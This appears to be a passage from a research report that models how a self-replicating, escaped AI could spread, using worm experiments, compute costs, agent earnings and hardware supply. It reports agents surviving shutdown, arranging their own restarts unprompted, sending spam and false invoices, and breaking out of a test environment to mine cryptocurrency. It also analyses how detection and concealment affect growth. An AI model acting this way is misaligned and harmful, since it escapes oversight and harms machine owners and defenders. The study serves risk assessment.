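Going from one machine to 20.4 in seven days takes 4.35 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. That is an average growth rate of 0.43 a day, about three times the rate in the earlier examples. The average is misleading, though, because the worm never doubled at a steady rate. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as "initially linear", then slowing. The worm reached half the network, 16 or 17 machines, in about five days. A population that doubled every 1.6 days would have had only about nine members by then, but its growth would have been speeding up. The worm added a little over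 three machines a day for the first five days and about two a day after that, so its doubling time rose from 1.2 days in the first period to more than six days in the second.

The worm's spread slowed at the end because easy targets were running out. The worm took control of one machine in all 15 of its attempts, and of another in only one attempt out of 54. The four most resistant machines accounted for 222 of the roughly 1,000 attempts across all the runs, and ten of those 222 succeeded. By the last days of a run, most of the copies must have been working on machines like these. Repeating each other's attempts still helped somewhat, because each copy reasoned a little differently and one occasionally succeeded.

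It doesn't explain why growth was linear from the beginning, when easy targets were plentiful. A likely reason is that the copies in each run shared limited access to the model, although Guan and colleagues don't draw this connection. They had too few graphics processors to give each virtual network its own, so all 15 runs shared a pool of 30. Each run could make about ten requests to the model at once, however many copies it contained, and one target could take hundreds of requests. That was plenty for two copies, but twenty had to share the same capacity. If that was the constraint, the total number of new copies per day stayed roughly fixed while g, the number per copy, fell as the population grew. This would be negative feedback from a shortage of compute, and it would have set in at a handful of copies.

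A worm living on stolen hardware could run into the same problem. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to run the model. The others would hold just the agent software and send their queries to a machine running the model. In the main experiments, every query went back through the chain of parents to the first machine and from there to the shared pool, so the 20.4 copies did not each have all the computing they needed. Guan and colleagues argue that their design has no single point of failure, but these runs couldn't test that. In a separate experiment, they gave the agent administrator access to machines with real graphics processors and asked it to set up the model there as well. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

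The 1.6-day figure can't be applied to the internet. Every machine on the test network had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or active firewall software. On the internet, most of the machines a copy tries would be unsuitable, which would slow it down. But the internet also has far more than 33 machines, so a worm there wouldn't run out of easy ones within a week. A newer model, or more processors per copy, would also speed it up. The experiment gives no good way to tell whether the real figure would be longer or shorter than 1.6 days.

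#### One copy missed

A run that the team excluded from its results is more informative about removing copies than any of the 15 it kept. The worm's code accidentally included a file of administrator passwords for the test network. The agent found the passwords and shared them among its copies, which then spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread across the network again.

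The surviving copy didn't have to start again, because the first wave had already obtained the passwords, which was the hardest step, and they still worked after the shutdown. Defenders in the same position would have to stop every copy, find out which passwords the AI had, and change them all.

In two other runs, the agent arranged for its copies to restart automatically after someone stopped them, though it had not been instructed to do so. Together with the Fudan team's restarting program, this suggests that models can already overcome the simplest form of removal, which is ending a process and doing nothing more.

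### What remains, and what nobody measured

Installing a copy on a suitable machine is largely no longer an obstacle for the best models, and neither is breaking into a machine with an easy flaw. A copy can now repeat the whole process. In 2025, models failed to pass identity checks or steal closely guarded weights. Later tests did not include either step, because they used open-weight models and machines that needed no account. It is therefore unclear how difficult these steps still are for the newest models, though AISI expected identity-check scores to improve substantially as image generation got better.

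The largest gap in the estimate of g is s, the share of machines that are suitable. Suppose that Qwen3.6-27B makes one attempt an hour and succeeds on a third of suitable machines. If every machine it tries is suitable, as in the test, each copy makes eight new ones a day and the population doubles about every two hours. If one machine in 100 is suitable, it doubles about every nine days. At one in 1,000, doubling takes nearly three months, and defenders who removed 1% of the copies each day would shrink the population. The slowdown is probably smaller in practice, because a copy could reject most unsuitable machines in much less than an hour. Even so, s, which no one measured, can change the doubling time from hours to months, while the improvement in p from 6% to 81% changes it by a factor of about 14. Anthropic's test on household devices concerns a different and much larger pool of machines.

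It's hard to say whether the measured values of p are too high or too low. AISI has found that the usual limits on compute in tests lower an agent's measured ability, and an escaped AI would set its own limits. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could raise scores if testers don't catch it. An agent that copies itself across three continents also gets more attention than agents that fail, so the best-known results may be too high.

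Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) raise that last worry in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade in their scheme, because the two studies they had on it conflicted. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The newer Palisade and Toronto studies would address part of the criticism, since they test the whole replication process and show copies making copies. But none of the 19 studies scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory, and the same objection applies to the two newer ones.

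It applies most strongly to survival. None of these experiments included people trying to find the AI and adapting as it responded. The Toronto network had no monitoring that could act against the worm, the Palisade servers had no defences, and the outside process in the Shanghai scenario followed a fixed routine. So the tests provide no estimate of d under pursuit or of k, the rate at which removal climbs as copies multiply. The worm's makers also chose not to let it hide, for safety reasons. This made its traces easy to recognise, and the effect of concealment on removal remains unknown.

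Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never fully close this gap. Researchers could narrow it by putting a live security team on a closed network with the worm and measuring what share of the copies the team removed each day at different population sizes. That would give a first value for k, though only for one company's network.

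## What a copy costs and what it can earn

The researchers who ran the replication tests supplied the machines, so none of the copies had to pay for them. An escaped AI on rented hardware pays by the hour, and it can afford another copy only if the existing ones earn more than they cost.

### The budget of one copy

Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model they tested, on two H100s, data-centre graphics processors that Nvidia launched in 2022. At two bytes each, the model's 122 billion weights would take up 244 gigabytes. The two chips have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, so the model fits only in compressed form.

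An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, two cost about $142 a day, which is the running cost c. An escaped AI might pay more, because it would be a new customer renting a little at a time and at short notice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 for completed rentals, in an index that gives large deals more weight, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The advertised price is probably the better guide, and comes to about $169 a day for two.

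Long contracts are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a price of $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. But according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, customers typically pay a quarter of the total in advance, which would be about $10,000 for two chips.

Rents can also change quickly. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. With steady earnings of $150 a day, a copy would have gone from a daily profit of $21 to a daily loss of $7.

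The copy's money buys tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces. Suppose the two chips produce 100 tokens a second when the model works on one task. That is 8.6 million tokens a day at about $16 per million. But the chips can handle many tasks at once, because each weight they fetch from memory can serve several tasks. If the chips produce 1,500 tokens a second across 20 tasks, output rises to 130 million tokens a day and the cost falls to about $1.10 per million. These speeds are rough assumptions, but a copy with one customer clearly wastes most of the hardware it pays for.

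Let r be a copy's daily income and K the money needed to start another copy. The surplus is r − c, so a copy pays for a new one in K/(r − c) days, and if it spends the whole surplus this way the growth rate is

g = (r − c)/K

Suppose a new copy needs a week's rent, $994, to live on until it finds work.

| Income per day | Surplus per day | Days to pay for another copy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
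| $150 | $8 | 124 | 86 days |
| $200 | $58 | 17 | 12 days |
| $280 | $138 | 7 | 5 days |
| $400 | $258 | 4 | 2.7 days |

For the number of copies to double every five days, as in the earlier examples, each copy has to earn nearly twice its rent. If defenders also remove a share d of the copies each day, each survivor needs a daily surplus of at least dK to replace them. At 10% a day that surplus is $99, so each copy must earn $241 a day just to keep their number steady. Copies that earned $150 a day couldn't replace losses of even 1% a day.

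### A shared market sets a ceiling

The table assumes that a copy's income doesn't depend on how many others there are. But if all the copies sell into one market worth R a day, each gets R/N on average. Growth stops when that share only just covers the running cost:

N* = R/c

If R is $1 million and c is $120 (H100s at $2.50 an hour), the ceiling is about 8,300 copies. At the late-November rent, it is about 7,000. The $1 million is only an illustration, because nobody has measured R for an escaped AI.

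This negative feedback starts late. Suppose a copy can do at most $280 worth of work a day. Until there are about 3,600 copies, the market has enough work for all of them, and the population doubles every five days. After that, incomes fall and growth slows, and the population reaches 95% of its ceiling about 16 days later. At the ceiling, all income goes on rent and none is left to replace lost copies, so removing 10% of copies each day lowers the ceiling to R/(c + dK), or about 4,100.

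Unlike most of the other limits, this one doesn't depend on anyone recognising the AI, because a provider cuts off any customer who stops paying.

A well-coordinated AI might stop copying itself much earlier. Once the copies have taken all the work, their combined surplus is R − cN, so each further copy adds $142 a day in costs and only takes work from the others. The surplus is largest at about 3,600 copies, when it is nearly $500,000 a day.

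R can change, too. An AI that learns a second kind of work, also worth $1 million a day, doubles its ceiling. Within one market, R is the price times the quantity sold, so if the copies halve their price and customers buy twice as much, R stays the same. People might buy much more software if it were cheap, which would raise R. They probably wouldn't file more tax returns, so cutting the price of tax preparation would lower R.

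### What agents have earned so far

AI agents' best business results come from simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored $15,515 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182. The higher score comes to at most $43 a day, less than a third of the daily rent on two H100s. One vending machine wouldn't occupy a model all day, so a copy might run several, but it would need customers for all of them.

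Finding real customers has been harder. In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm, where people made the coffee and an agent on Google's Gemini model managed the business with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the agent arranged electricity, permits and wholesale accounts, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes forgot the bread. In its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. It was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and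 that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company's San Francisco store had also been losing money fast.

An escaped AI wouldn't have to pay for premises or baristas, so two recent tests of online businesses are more relevant. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Together, the models made nothing and spent about $360 on transactions. Running them cost about $2,800, or $133 per model per day, which is close to the rent on two H100s. Most of the models chose to sleep for much of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

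Dishonesty didn't help them either. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that someone complained in public. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have paid.

The second test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The resources for each business included a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents weren't allowed to approach strangers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking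 a chatbot.

All 15 businesses opened by AI models lost money. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $698, but lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, $89 per business. It sold nothing because it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, though Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

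Claude's revenue was about $44 a day per business, before costs. Few businesses make a profit in 77 hours, and an escaped AI might have months. It could also ignore the rules, although the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test had few rules and earned less. The results suggest that the newest models can find a few paying customers but don't yet earn enough to support themselves.

#### Freelance work and agents that pay for themselves

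An escaped AI could sell its labour instead of inventing a business. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a leading agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of real freelance projects, such as game development and architectural design. At that rate, a copy that attempted one project a day would need an average fee of nearly $5,700 to cover its rent. At a 50% success rate, it would need $284. The 2.5% figure dates from late 2025 and is surely too low for current models. It also covers complete projects across many trades, whereas an AI could choose only the projects it does well.

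Qu and colleagues set out, without running an experiment, what an agent would need to support itself indefinitely. Its expected income must at least equal the cost of running the model, tools and services, rented machines, payment fees, and failed attempts that it has to repeat. An agent can therefore finish a job and still lose money on it. The cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook, and neither the freelance test nor most others report it.

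They accept that agents can't yet reliably cover their costs, but they think this will only delay self-supporting agents, since an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or for part of the time. Being able to survive on part-time profits somewhat weakens the limit that income places on growth. An AI that rents chips by the hour can give them up when work is scarce and keep only its files and savings, which cost very little to store. A shortage of income would then reduce the number of running copies without wiping out the population.

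They also cite a much lower running cost of about a dollar an hour for one efficient model in some configurations. At $24 a day, the same $1 million market would support nearly 42,000 copies. Two H100s cost almost six times as much. A copy that gets its answers from a company's model service can pay the lower price because the company shares its chips among many customers.

### The price of stolen computing

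If an AI hijacks the machines it runs on, c seems to fall to zero. Guan and colleagues write of their worm that "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero". This is nearly right for money, since the machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity, and whoever released the worm pays no more for the thousandth copy than for the first. If c is zero, R/c has no upper limit, so income no longer limits the population.

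But the AI still risks exposing itself each time it tries to make a copy. Suppose it takes m attempts to make one copy, each attempt has a chance e of alerting a defender, and each alert leads to the loss of L copies. The AI then loses an average of m × e × L copies for every one it gains, and grows only if that number is less than 1. The Toronto worm needed about three attempts per new copy. If each alert leads to the loss of one copy, the worm can keep growing as long as fewer than one attempt in three alerts a defender. If defenders learn enough from each alert to find and remove 50 copies, the limit falls to one attempt in 150.

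An escaped AI risks the same exposure when it replaces machines that their owners restart or discard. A copy that uses two H100s around the clock takes $142 worth of computing a day, and the owner will probably investigate the loss. A small model on a household device would attract less attention.

An AI could also mix stolen and rented machines. If half its copies run on stolen machines, the average running cost per copy halves, and a market worth R a day can support twice as many copies. The stolen computing would subsidize a population that couldn't survive on its earnings alone.

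### What a more capable AI gains and pays

A more capable AI should earn more per copy, need fewer attempts per job and be able to enter markets closed to weaker models. Higher earnings and fewer attempts raise r, which speeds up growth, while new markets raise both R and the ceiling. But until r exceeds c, an improvement only reduces the losses. A copy whose income tripled from $43 to $130 a day still couldn't pay for two H100s, but another $70 a day would let the population double every 12 days. Poor results in today's trials therefore give little warning of when self-supporting growth might begin.

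A given level of ability also gets cheaper. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) compared models on 63 runs of programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5 completed 57 runs for $146, while its successor, Fable 5.1, completed 58 for $75. Better models account for much of this kind of saving, since chips have recently become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis's index of H100 chip rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, but rents have since risen because chips are scarce.

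At any one time, however, the best models tend to cost the most. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 completed 52 runs for $49 in the same series of tests. Going from Grok 4.6 to Fable 5.1 buys six more successes for another $26, or over four dollars each, compared with less than one dollar each for the first 52. For an AI that runs its own weights, the extra cost can be much larger. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to a quarter of its size, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s would hold it, with some memory to spare, for $566 a day. To cover that cost, each copy would have to earn four times as much as one running on two chips, and a market worth $1 million a day would support only about 1,800 such copies.

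An escaped AI might therefore do better with many cheap copies than with a few highly capable ones. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself more often than a larger model from the same family in Air and colleagues' test, ran on a single chip. For difficult jobs, the AI could rent more hardware for a few hours, as long as the fee for the job covered the rental.

### Competition from lawful services

Lawful companies can sell everything an escaped AI can sell openly, often using the same model. A company that runs Qwen3.5-122B can sign long contracts for its chips, keep them busy with work from many customers and advertise under its own name. It doesn't lose machines to takedowns or use tokens to hide. If competition pushes the price of a task down towards such a company's costs, an escaped AI with higher costs loses money on every sale. R, the part of the market that the AI can win at a price that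 covers its costs, may then be close to zero even if the whole market is worth billions of dollars a day.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market where agents bid for jobs and the platform chose among them by price and reputation. AI workers don't need a living wage, and when the platform published the winning prices, they kept undercutting each other. In a contest between eight language models, the one with the largest market share won its jobs at an average of 55% of the advertised budget.

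An agreement among the sellers could keep prices up, but it might not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another simulation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to two rival models and soon sold below it. Copies of one AI might stick to such an agreement with each other, but lawful competitors would have no reason to join.

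The lack of a reputation would also handicap an escaped AI. In Chiu and colleagues' market, an agent could take several jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share, especially when all the jobs were alike. An escaped AI that keeps losing accounts, or abandons them to avoid notice, has to start again each time as an unknown seller. It can charge less to make up for this, but that reduces its surplus.

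Businesses run entirely by AI would add to the pressure on an escaped AI's earnings. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that he expects companies with no human staff to undercut existing firms. They would undercut an escaped AI as well, since its main advantage over human workers is that it needs no wages, and these companies wouldn't pay wages either.

This argument has some gaps. When chips are scarce, lawful companies can charge well above their costs, which leaves room for a less efficient seller. Some customers want work that lawful services refuse to do, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that crime pays better. But criminals already compete for that income, and they can use open-weight models too. The argument is weakest for an AI better than anything on sale, such as a stolen model that its developer hasn't released. It could charge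 high prices for work that no one else could do, until a lawful service caught up. An AI built on open weights would have no such lead, because every competitor can download the same weights.

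## Hardware supply

Each copy of an escaped AI needs enough memory to hold its weights, and the world has a limited supply of suitable memory. This limits the number of copies that can run, no matter how much money the AI has, although the limit may be so high that something else stops the AI first.

### Memory and speed

A model compressed to a quarter of its original size takes up about half a gigabyte per billion weights, plus some working memory for its current task. Without the working memory, a model with 27 billion weights needs about 13.5 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs about 500. If a model is too large for one machine, several machines can each hold a part of it.

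Speed depends largely on how fast the machine can read its memory, because it normally has to read all of a model's weights for each token it generates. Some models are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could generate at most about 250 tokens a second for one task with the 27-billion-weight model.

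In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with one billion weights, stored in a 768-megabyte file, wrote about 13 tokens a second on it. The board therefore read roughly 10 gigabytes from memory per second, more than 300 times slower than an H100. Even if the 27-billion-weight model could fit on that board, it would write less than one token a second.

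### How many machines there are

The best public count of data-centre chips comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. The unit compares computing speed. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure memory, but the main newer chips have about 80 gigabytes or more per H100-equivalent, and the H100 itself has 80.

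The total must be much higher by now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Tripling means that about 10 million of the 15 million were added in 2025. If installations in 2026 only matched that number, the stock would reach about 25 million by the end of the year. If they grew 2.7-fold again, it would reach about 42 million. An estimate of 40 million seems reasonable given how fast AI companies are spending, but it's an extrapolation.

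The estimate for graphics cards is based on the number of PCs. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that 255 million PCs will ship in 2026, down 13.9% from the year before. At around that pace, people have bought over 1.3 billion PCs in five years. If one in 30 has a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, there are about 45 million such cards. Household devices are even harder to count, and the table's assumption of 500 million with 4 gigabytes each could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

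| Class of hardware | Rough stock | Copies of a trillion-weight model on 1% of it | Copies of a 27-billion-weight model on 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | 40 million H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Graphics cards with 16 GB | 45 million | 11,000 | 450,000 |
| Household devices with 4 GB | 500 million | 24,000 | 330,000 |

Each copy of the larger model gets eight H100s, as in the earlier cost estimate, or about the same memory spread over 40 graphics cards or some 210 household devices. Each copy of the smaller model gets one H100, one graphics card or 15 household devices. Five copies of the smaller model would fit on one H100, so the 400,000 copies could be 2 million. The larger model's figures for graphics cards and household devices are theoretical, because a model split over that many machines connected by home internet would be too slow to be much use.

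Phones would add a lot of memory. IDC expects 1.09 billion shipments in 2026, and sales over four years probably come to nearly 5 billion. But phones run on batteries and generally have better security than cheap TV boxes.

An AI that pays for its computing would probably run out of customers long before it reached these hardware limits. Renting 400,000 H100s at the late-November price would cost about $28 million a day, while the $1 million market in the earlier example would support about 7,000 copies on two H100s each.

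A shortage of machines would do little to slow an escaped AI until it had taken a large share of them. In the Code Red equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of suitable machines already taken, so an AI that has taken a tenth of them grows only about 10% more slowly than at the start. A larger supply of machines would not delay the shortage much. A population that doubles every five days grows from one copy to 50,000 in 78 days, and tripling the number of chips would add only eight days of growth.

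Each copy can also do the work of many agents, since a chip can handle many tasks at once. If each of the 50,000 large copies handled 20 tasks at a time, together they would do the work of a million agents.

### The memory shortage

AI companies have bought so much memory that makers of phones and PCs can't get enough. Long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of all capacity for the two main types of memory chip, according to Faisal. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments fell to 255.3 million in the third quarter, a record drop. IDC forecasts that in 2027 shipments will fall another 12.6% to 953 million, the lowest since 2012, and the average phone will cost $682, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026)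 reports that IDC also expects PC shipments to fall 11.2% in 2027, with cheap machines hit hardest, and the shortage to last until late 2028.

A fall in device sales does little to limit an escaped AI that hijacks devices, because it barely changes the number already in use. The drop in 2026 is about 180 million phones, compared with the nearly 5 billion sold over four years. It might even help the AI a little, because people keep their old devices for longer, and manufacturers often stop updating old devices. But old devices also tend to have less memory, and manufacturers may put less into new ones to keep prices down.

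The shortage has a bigger effect on where new memory goes. Half of it goes to AI, mostly in data centres. A capable model would run best there, but professional staff look after the machines. An escaped AI could therefore grow with the supply of good hardware only by running where people are most likely to be watching.

### A model on TV boxes

In a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman looked at whether an AI could do without data centres. They accept that data-centre chips would be a high-value target for an AI worm but argue that the worm wouldn't strictly need them. The study has several separate experiments, and their results are easy to confuse.

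Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes an experiment that concerned only hardware. The researchers split a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second.

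That is about 34,000 tokens a day. At the $1.10 per million tokens estimated earlier for a well-used pair of H100s, a day's output is worth less than four cents. A copy running on TV boxes could therefore earn almost nothing by selling its work, though it wouldn't need to if it paid no rent.

The cluster might still be able to spread. Suppose that taking over one box and setting up its part of the model takes 30,000 tokens, or 300 decisions of 100 tokens each. The cluster would need most of a day per box and about 13 days for the 15 boxes needed for a new copy, even if every attempt worked and reading took no time. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. The cluster could reach that if it worked out the method once and reused it on similar boxes with little further reasoning, or if the model needed fewer boxes.

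A copy spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If each box has a 1% chance of dropping out on a given day, for example because its owner unplugs it, all 15 stay up 86% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they all stay up 46% of the time. The AI would need spare boxes and a way to move parts of the model between them, which would use more memory.

In another experiment, a small model with 9 billion weights tried to get AI software working on nine types of unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight. An escaped AI might need this ability to use household devices, which vary much more than data-centre servers.

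The researchers tested spreading on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

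Only models too big for a household device completed the whole chain. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman, who acknowledged that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any new training. In the growth equation, p would then rise as the population got older. This positive feedback probably wouldn't last long, since the success rate can't exceed 100%, but it would mean that estimates of the growth rate based on the first few copies are too low.

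#### Criticism of the tests

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI, that they explicitly told it to spread, and that they set up the target machines to require no login. According to Nolan, Kurtzer wrote that they had designed the test to work and still hadn't shown what they had claimed in their headline.

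The instruction to spread is a minor weakness of the study, which tested what the models could do rather than what they would choose to do. A criminal could give the same instruction. The missing login is a more serious problem, and according to Saxton, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because of it. Some real devices are also left open, but most presumably aren't, and a worm that has to search for the open ones would spread more slowly. The study gives a value for p under easy conditions but provides little information about s, the share of attempts that reach a suitable machine.

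In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Criminals already run botnets on hijacked TV boxes without any AI. This supports part of Anthropic's case, because it shows that many such devices are vulnerable. It also means that criminals already control some of the devices an AI could hijack most easily.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

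Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

A sudden improvement of this kind is plausible. If replication takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all ten in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes them in 60%. So a modest gain on the individual steps, which small models can often do already, would produce a large gain on the whole task. Earlier in the year, Qwen3.6-27B, which is within Zhou and Freeman's limit of 30 billion weights, had also copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' runs. Installing a model was easier in those runs than on a TV box, because the targets were servers with a suitable graphics processor, but the model also had to break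 into them.

No small model is known to have completed Anthropic's test by early December. The forecast could still turn out right in the less than four weeks left. It could also miss by a few months, but that would make little practical difference.

The argument is weaker on whether a small model is small enough to run on a device like a TV box. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes when compressed. That fits on a good graphics card, but a TV box has only 4 gigabytes, and its operating system uses some of that. Saxton wanted to try a model with 4 billion weights on the board that runs the lights, but it needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes and the board had only 3 free, so Saxton's script did not run it. The one-billion-weight model that did fit passed six of eight simple checks. It followed three plain rules and turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33, but tried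 to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list of devices in its prompt. A test of one board and one older model proves little, but a model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to manage a long series of steps on a stranger's device.

A model that fits on a single 4-gigabyte device could have only about 3 billion weights, a tenth of Zhou and Freeman's limit. If the size needed for a given ability halves every six months, a tenfold reduction would take about 20 months. If it halves every three months, the reduction would take about 10. Counting from the end of 2026, a capable replicator that fits on one cheap device might then appear between late 2027 and the second half of 2028. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far, because a very small model may not have room for all the information it needs.

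An escaped AI could grow much faster if a capable model fit on one device. Judging by Saxton's measurements, a model with 3 billion weights would write about four tokens a second on similar hardware. At that speed, the same 30,000 tokens would take about two hours, compared with 13 days for the cluster of 15 boxes, and would produce a complete copy. The supply of suitable devices, and the work of finding them, would then limit growth more than the speed of the hardware.

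### Buying in bulk

When data-centre chips are scarce, an AI that needs them has to take them from other customers. How much this raises rents depends on how many chips it wants. Suppose that a 10% rise in rents makes other customers cut back by 5%. An AI that wanted 1% of all chips would then raise rents by about 2%, and one that wanted 10% would raise them by about 20%. For comparison, rents rose by 22% in the month to early September.

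The effect would be stronger if the AI could use only the short-term rental market, because companies hold many chips for their own use or under long contracts. If only one chip in 20 is available at short notice, 1% of all chips is a fifth of that market, and taking it would raise rents by around 40%. The AI would pay the higher price on everything it rented, so each new copy would make the existing ones more expensive to run. This negative feedback would start well before machines ran short.

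Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, but says this could change significantly in the next few years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster. If such companies take up most of the remaining supply, an escaped AI would have fewer chips to rent even as the total stock grew.

A large customer would also attract attention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the biggest users, had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. An AI with 400,000 would have a sixth to two-fifths as many. Its chips and their data centres could need as much as 500 megawatts, about a tenth of New York City's consumption according to The Decoder. Nobody could build such a site unnoticed, but if the AI rented the same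 chips in small lots from many providers, each provider would see only the electricity bill for the chips it rented out.

Market data would not reveal a smaller population of AI copies. The 7,000 copies that a $1 million market could support would use 14,000 H100s, or 0.035% of the estimated stock. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips usually have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction, because manufacturers don't consistently disclose their sales. That margin is too wide to reveal the use of 14,000 chips, or even 400,000.

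An agent already inside a data centre may not have to rent hardware. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* recounts a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In principle, another agent could take computing power in the same way to run copies of itself.

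### Tracking chips

Governments have tried to control where advanced chips go, mainly to keep them out of rival countries. The United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also require exported chips to have a means of checking their location, and exporters would have to report chips that were diverted or tampered with. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia announced that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

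A location check would do little against an escaped AI on rented hardware, because the chip would be in a lawful data centre, where its owner said it was. The check shows where a chip is, but not what it's computing or for whom. It would also miss graphics cards and TV boxes unless lawmakers extended it to them, which would mean tracking hundreds of millions of cheap products.

Location checks would be more useful against an AI that bought chips through front companies and installed them at its own site. A rich and well-established AI might want to do this because a provider could no longer cut it off. Investigators who found one such site could also use sales and location records to look for others. To limit growth on rented chips, though, a rule would have to cover the customer as well as the chip.

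### Small machines and large models

As AI improves, a given ability needs less hardware, so more of the world's machines can support it. A task that needs eight H100s today may need one graphics card in a few years. For that task, hardware would then limit an escaped AI's growth less, even if nobody made another chip.

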